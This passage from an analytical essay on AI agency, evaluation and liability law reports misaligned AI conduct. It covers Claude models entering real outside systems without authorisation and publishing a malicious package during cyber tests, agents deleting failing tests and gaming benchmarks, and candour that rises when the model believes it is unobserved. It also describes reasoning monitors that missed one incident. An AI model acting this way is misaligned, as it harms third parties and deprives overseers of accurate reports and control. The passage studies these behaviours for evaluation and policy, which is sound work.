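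Detection is another source of error. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that most tests rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This should make the count more reliable for planted shortcuts, though an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

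Gray Swan lists the test under "Loss of control", and the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the result to higher-stakes settings. Some support for this comes from an Anthropic study from August, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But an agent might also take more care when a mistake would obviously do serious harm. Evaluators could test this by running the cache scenario twice, once with a file that takes a minute to rebuild and once with the only copy of a hospital's records.

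A low score needs the same caution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes gaming harder but does not stop a developer from training on similar tasks. The two scores show that Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's scenarios, but they do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is honest.

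### The evidence for recklessness

Anthropic had to interpret model behaviour that had real victims. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

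In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the three incidents known at the time. The company then thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Its findings rest on several kinds of evidence:

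| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The models entered real systems without authorisation | Logged actions |
| The models did not try to hide their actions or pursue goals beyond the task | Logged actions and reasoning text, where Anthropic found no sign of either |
| Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation | Reasoning text |
| Stronger hints that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not clearly what it did | Reruns from edited transcripts |
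| Mythos 5 may have been less sure than it sounded | Tools for reading the model's internal activity, which support this only weakly |
| Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly | Anthropic's interpretation of all the evidence |

The case for bias depends partly on how separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the results from the incident. Anthropic showed them each result in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. It ignored the question after 27% of its actions. It called the results simulated after 72%, which is stronger evidence of bias.

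The reruns are stronger evidence because they isolate the effect of a single change. Hints that the internet was real, added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took the harmful step in about 45% of runs, with or without the hints. But when it was told outright in a line of output that the target was live, it never went ahead by the original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

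A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the behaviour 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", which fits the earlier finding that agents tend to copy their own past behaviour. This effect, rather than a decision to accept a risk the model had weighed, could explain part of what looks like indifference to harm.

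Whether "reckless" is the right word depends on its definition. A reckless driver usually knows about the danger and takes the risk anyway. Anthropic defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and the actions and reruns support that label without any claim about what the model knew. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer to the ordinary meaning because it wrote that its target was a real company and attacked without checking whether it had permission, though this reading relies on its reasoning text. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

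"No concealment" is also a narrower finding than it sounds. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the actions, but Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The logs therefore support the claim that the model did not hide its actions, but not that it was candid about them. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and has given METR access to investigate independently.

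Anthropic found that the models pursued the assigned task too far, but TechSpot wrote that they "went rogue", which suggests that they had abandoned their instructions for aims of their own.

### Low agency and serious harm

It would be just as wrong to find this reassuring, because a low score on one dimension of agency is little evidence about risk when the others are high. On a measure of whether a system has its own goals, such as the upper levels of Presgraves's scale, these models would score low for the incidents. They stuck to the exercise, worked alone and did not resist oversight. But they also worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run with access to the real internet, so they had a great deal of autonomy and causal reach.

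Summerfield and colleagues come close to this mistake when they argue that the ability to scheme is less dangerous without the propensity to do so, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true if those people mean well and think of everything, but in the Anthropic incidents, none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope. Compliance removes one source of risk but leaves the risks from bad or incomplete instructions and from malicious users.

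When Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, the company lost them whether or not anything in the model counts as an intention. Some readers therefore make the opposite error when they dismiss such behaviour because a language model "has no real intentions". Summerfield and colleagues offer a more careful version of this argument. They say a model may be playing a role that the evaluators wrote, much as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without having a tendency to crime. This is a good reason not to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere from one dramatic scenario, but it doesn't help the owner of a system that the model has entered.

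Engineers can also predict and oversee a model's behaviour without settling whether it has intentions. They can use Anthropic's reruns to predict that a recent reminder about scope will work better than an old one, and that an outright statement will work better than a hint. Anthropic found that its monitors for reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

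Incidents can also be sorted by harm instead of motive. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to classify them. It rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and lists 45 cases of tampering with tests. The site labels the complaints "Reports, not verified events". Because people chose which complaints to post, the 3.4% rated severe doesn't show how often agents cause severe harm.

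### What a careful report states

Cotra observes that AI companies do not normally make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies should test such claims and publish the results. A claim must be specific enough to be proved false. Evaluators could test the claim that "the agent deletes failing tests in fewer than 1% of runs under these conditions", but "the agent is trustworthy" is too vague.

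A careful report on the coding agent might contain the following, with made-up results:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System and scaffold | The model version, the scaffold version, the full instructions, permission to delete files, and the date |
| Measure | The agent deleted the failing test in 14 of 200 runs (7%) |
| Control condition | When the instructions said that a missing test would count as a failure, it deleted the test in 1 of 200 runs |
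| Rival explanations | The agent may have thought the test was out of date, or that deleting it was allowed |
| Claims not made | Nothing about other tasks or scaffolds, or about whether the agent meant to deceive the programmer |

With 200 runs, the true rate for this task could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%, and the report should give that range. The control condition suggests that the deletions depended on what they achieved. But the agent might also have taken the new instruction to mean that deleting tests was unwelcome, much as Astra learned from Hoang's definition not to use an engine. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator could add a third condition in which the instructions discourage deletion but the suite still passes without the file. If the agent then deleted the test about as often as before, the change in what a deletion achieved would better explain the control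 result.

Many people will see only the title of an evaluation report. "Coding agent deleted a failing test in 7% of runs" is less exciting than "Coding agent cheats", but it gives programmers a specific behavior to look for.

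## Misreadings in law and policy

Lawyers use "agent" and "autonomy" differently from both engineers and philosophers. Confusing these meanings can leave an injured person with nobody to sue, or a dangerous system unregulated.

### Agent and autonomy as legal terms

At common law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often follow, both have to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Courts judge this agreement by outward signs, even though agreement sounds like a mental state. Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the relationship exists if a reasonable person would judge that it does.

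Only legal persons can be agents in this sense, so a coding agent does not qualify, and the Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company can be an agent even though it has no mind apart from its staff's. A person or company that only carries out the principal's exact instructions, without acting independently, can also be an agent.

US contract law has a separate term, *electronic agent*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines it as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to an electronic message without human review. Under Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. A thermostat that ordered heating oil whenever the tank ran low could be an electronic agent.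 The label would help establish that the householder had bought the oil, but would imply nothing else about the thermostat.

The European Union's AI Act uses "autonomy" to define what it regulates. Under Article 3(1), which has applied since February 2025, an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. This requires so little autonomy that an ordinary thermostat would have enough. The thermostat falls outside the Act because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

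| Legal term | What it requires | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at common law | A legal person who agrees to act for another and under their control | No | No |
| Electronic agent | An automated means of doing business without individual review | Only if it does business, such as ordering oil | Yes, if it buys or sells something |
| AI system under the EU Act | Some independence from people, and outputs inferred from inputs | No | Yes |

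None of these three terms requires a system to have a mind, so a court that applies one of them has not found that the system acts for reasons.

### Autonomy as a defence

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

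According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Those words are Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that Air Canada never explained, though people who retell the case sometimes attribute the theory to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

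Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada, because a principal normally answers for what an agent says on its behalf. A company also answers for its website. The airline could avoid responsibility only if the chatbot were an independent party, like a stranger who gives a passenger bad advice at the airport. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He did not need to know how autonomous the chatbot was, and Air Canada gave no information about its nature.

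California has put a similar rule into statute. AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI much as the EU does, covering systems whose autonomy varies, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the system reached any particular level of autonomy.

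AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) mentions late amendments to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also lets them present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the coding agent deletes the only test for double charges and customers then pay twice, the payment company cannot argue that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that the agent's developer was partly at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

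Defendants could still rely on an agent's autonomy through the foreseeability argument, because its independence may be what made its behaviour hard to foresee. How much this helps them will depend largely on how specific the foresight has to be. They will gain little from the exception if courts require only that someone could foresee that an agent with permission to delete files would sometimes delete the wrong one. But if courts require foresight of the particular deletion, AB 316 may change few outcomes.

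### Whom people see as the cause

Jurors also bring their own ideas about causes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five experiments on such ideas with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

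In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money and left the method open. They rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and the user at 42. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided, with over 50 people in each version:

| What the AI decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
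| The method: the user asked only for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado interpret this as an effect of autonomy. But only the user in the first row asks for a crime, which could explain much of the drop in the user's ratings. Between the second and third rows, the user stays innocent and the AI becomes much more autonomous, yet the ratings barely change. A cleaner test would include a user who asks for a crime but leaves the method to the AI. If that user's ratings stayed near 82 and 87, the criminal request would matter more than the AI's autonomy.

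The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A person who chose to hack after a request for money was rated 93 for causation and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Participants held the AI responsible, but less than a person who did the same thing.

The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people who blame an AI may still blame its developer, which is some evidence against the fear that talk of AI agency always protects companies.

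The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 among other participants who read about a single AI system, even though the user did the same thing in both stories. A defendant who used an agent might therefore benefit from describing its scaffold and model as separate actors, and a judge might want to ask whether that division has any bearing on what the user did.

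These are opinions about fictional cases, and Carro and Lagnado do not offer them as a guide to who ought to pay. The experiments don't test whether the word "agent" shifts blame, since they changed the story and not just the label. But they suggest why a rule like AB 316's could matter. Without it, a defendant could encourage jurors to attribute the harm to the AI, which has no money to pay damages.

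### Legal personhood

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status that would make "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" into "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a status, but the idea shows how people can turn a description of a system's behaviour into an argument about its legal status.

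The best case for limited personhood is that it would let an AI system hold money or insurance, so that a victim could sue the system when its developer had closed down or nobody could find the person who started it. This argument has little to do with minds. Companies can own property, make contracts and appear in court, and nobody infers that a company has feelings. A similar status for AI systems could exclude the right to vote or to refuse to be switched off.

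Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Roman corporate bodies, modern companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without any such human, and giving them legal status would not supply one. If the law required a responsible human for each agent, it could hold that human accountable without making the agent a person.

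Legal personhood might still be a convenient way to set money aside for victims, but compulsory insurance could do this too. Personhood could also shield owners from liability. Suppose a company gives its trading agent 50,000 dollars and separate legal status, and the agent causes 2 million dollars of damage. If the victims can sue only the agent, they recover 2.5% of their losses, and the company keeps whatever it earned from the agent before the damage occurred.

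Legal personhood for an AI system might serve to compensate people it harms or to protect the system for its own sake, and autonomy is the wrong test for both. For compensation, lawmakers need to know how much harm the system could do and whether its owner can pay. A closely supervised system that can move large sums of money may need more insurance than an independent one that sorts photographs. For protection, they need to know whether the system is a moral patient, which an autonomy score does not measure. Even if it is, personhood may not be the right way to protect it, since cruelty laws protect animals that are not legal persons.

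*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) favours attributing an AI system's conduct to people and institutions. Its framework, as the law firm Jones Walker summarises it, separates status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). A court could then treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for a specific legal purpose without giving the agent rights. The paper draws partly on experiments that test how persistently agents pursue goals. This use of descriptive measures is more defensible than basing personhood on them, but the results on goal drift suggest that a court should ask whether the experiment used the same scaffold and instructions as the agent in the case.

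Pope Leo XIV also opposes AI personhood. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported. This resembles Véliz's worry about blaming software. The objection is strong against a status that would replace the liability of the people involved, but weaker against one that would leave them liable and add a source of money. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out both kinds of status by passing laws against granting AI legal personhood.

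### Duties that start at one level of autonomy

A regulator that wants to concentrate on the most independent systems would be mistaken to make autonomy the only trigger for oversight. Grading autonomy is still useful, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, because identical standards for very different agents would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

Safin and Balta use the term *Supertool* for a configuration that combines low autonomy with powerful and often irreversible actions. A person triggers each step, and the system updates an official record or sends a formal notice. The payment company's repair console is a Supertool. A law that required backups only for systems at autonomy level 4 or above would exempt the console, which can delete live payment records, but would cover the night watch, which can only read.

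Safin and Balta regard the Supertool as a workable design even under strict rules, because a human is in charge of every step. That is reasonable if the human really decides, but a company could add an approval button just to get below the threshold. An engineer who approves 600 commands an hour has six seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a long command.

Such thresholds already exist for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from 0 to 5, a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the human takes over on request. At level 4, it does not need a human under those conditions. The levels indicate who is supposed to be driving, not how dangerous the car is, since the same car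 at the same speed hits a pedestrian just as hard at level 2 as at level 4.

A low automation level does not make a driving system safe. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Legal rules can also depend on a system's level. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020 that a feature for driving on city streets was level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing self-driving cars. The classification was correct under the SAE's definitions because the driver had to supervise, but the problem was that the testing rules depended on it. NHTSA avoided this gap in 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as more automated ones.

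A better rule would match each duty to the property that makes it necessary. Applied to the payment company's three deployments, such rules might look like this:

| Duty | When it would apply | Night watch | Repair console | Unattended repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep backups | The system can make changes that are hard to undo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check that approvers read what they approve | The system can make such changes, and safety depends on approval | No | Yes | No |
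| Block dangerous commands automatically | The system can make such changes without approval | No | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids a single autonomy threshold. It classes many systems as high-risk according to their use, so software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a person makes every final choice. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Annex XIII lists autonomy alongside other considerations, such as which tools a model can access. Classification by use is harder to apply to a general coding agent, which may have no single use when it goes on sale.

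### Liability without a finding about minds

Some laws apply only to people who acted with a certain intention. For example, a US public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an AI system has no intentions, a company might avoid liability by using the system to make such statements.

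Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to prevent this. Courts could ascribe intention to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what the actor had in mind. The law has long used both methods. Negligence law holds a careless driver to the standard of a reasonable one, and contract law goes by what a party appeared to mean. In either case, the people and companies behind the program would be liable.

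Ayres and Balkin also explain why their standard would not be unfair to AI systems. Courts require proof of a guilty state of mind partly to protect freedom, since people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may stop saying useful things. They argue that current programs have no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But a developer who could be sued for every false sentence about a politician might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose true information as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not excuse a human who defames someone with actual malice. That is true, but their standard would also reach companies that were merely careless.

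They compare the developer of a language model that makes false statements to the maker of a defective product rather than to a careless journalist. The developer would have to take reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings. Anyone who published the output would have a separate duty to check it. They mention the case of the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown negligence, so victims can still lose under an objective standard.

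Ayres and Balkin start by claiming that current AI agents lack intentions "in the way that humans do". The dispute between interpretationists and their critics shows that this is less settled than it sounds. Their proposal would still work if they were wrong, because an objective standard applies in the same way whether or not the agent intended anything. A legal standard that ascribes intentions to the agent is easier to misread. If a judge ruled that the coding agent "intended" to remove the check on double charges, the ruling would be a way of deciding who pays, but a newspaper could easily report it as a discovery about the agent.

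In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the law of agency to identify what can go wrong, and sets aside philosophical notions of agency at the start. Three problems carry over from human agents:

- **Information.** An agent often knows things its principal does not. The programmer learned about the deleted test only from the log.
- **Authority.** A principal rarely specifies everything an agent may do, and the programmer's request left room for the deletion.
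- **Loyalty.** An agent is supposed to serve the principal's interests, and a coding agent that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug does not.

The usual remedies fit AI agents less well. A principal can pay a human agent a commission, sue them or watch their work, but a coding agent has no use for a commission and no assets to lose, and it may run more commands in an hour than anyone can check. Kolt therefore proposes rules based on inclusivity, visibility and liability, so that agents also serve people besides their users, outsiders can see what agents do, and someone pays for the harm agents cause.

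Loyalty can be dangerous if the principal wants something illegal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws, including by refusing a principal's illegal instructions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) raises the concern that these approaches rely heavily on common law and leave out civil law and other legal traditions. This matters in practice because most EU countries have civil-law systems. They have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence.

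Several US proposals would also make it easier for victims to recover damages. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not need to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control", so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that a person had approved the action. The bill is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force by itself.

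The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, had released an outline on 19 November 2026. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was still a draft, and Congress had passed neither of the two rival bills on frontier AI. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

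A rule like this would probably cover the outside organisations whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests. It might also cover customers whom the payment software charged twice, but probably not the programmer who set the coding agent to work and lost a file. The word "unintended" could cause trouble if the final text does not specify whose intention counts. A court can look at the developer's instructions, training methods and internal messages to judge what the developer intended, but if the model's intention counts, the victim's compensation could depend on whether a language model can intend anything. The sponsors could prevent this by writing "actions that the developer did not intend".
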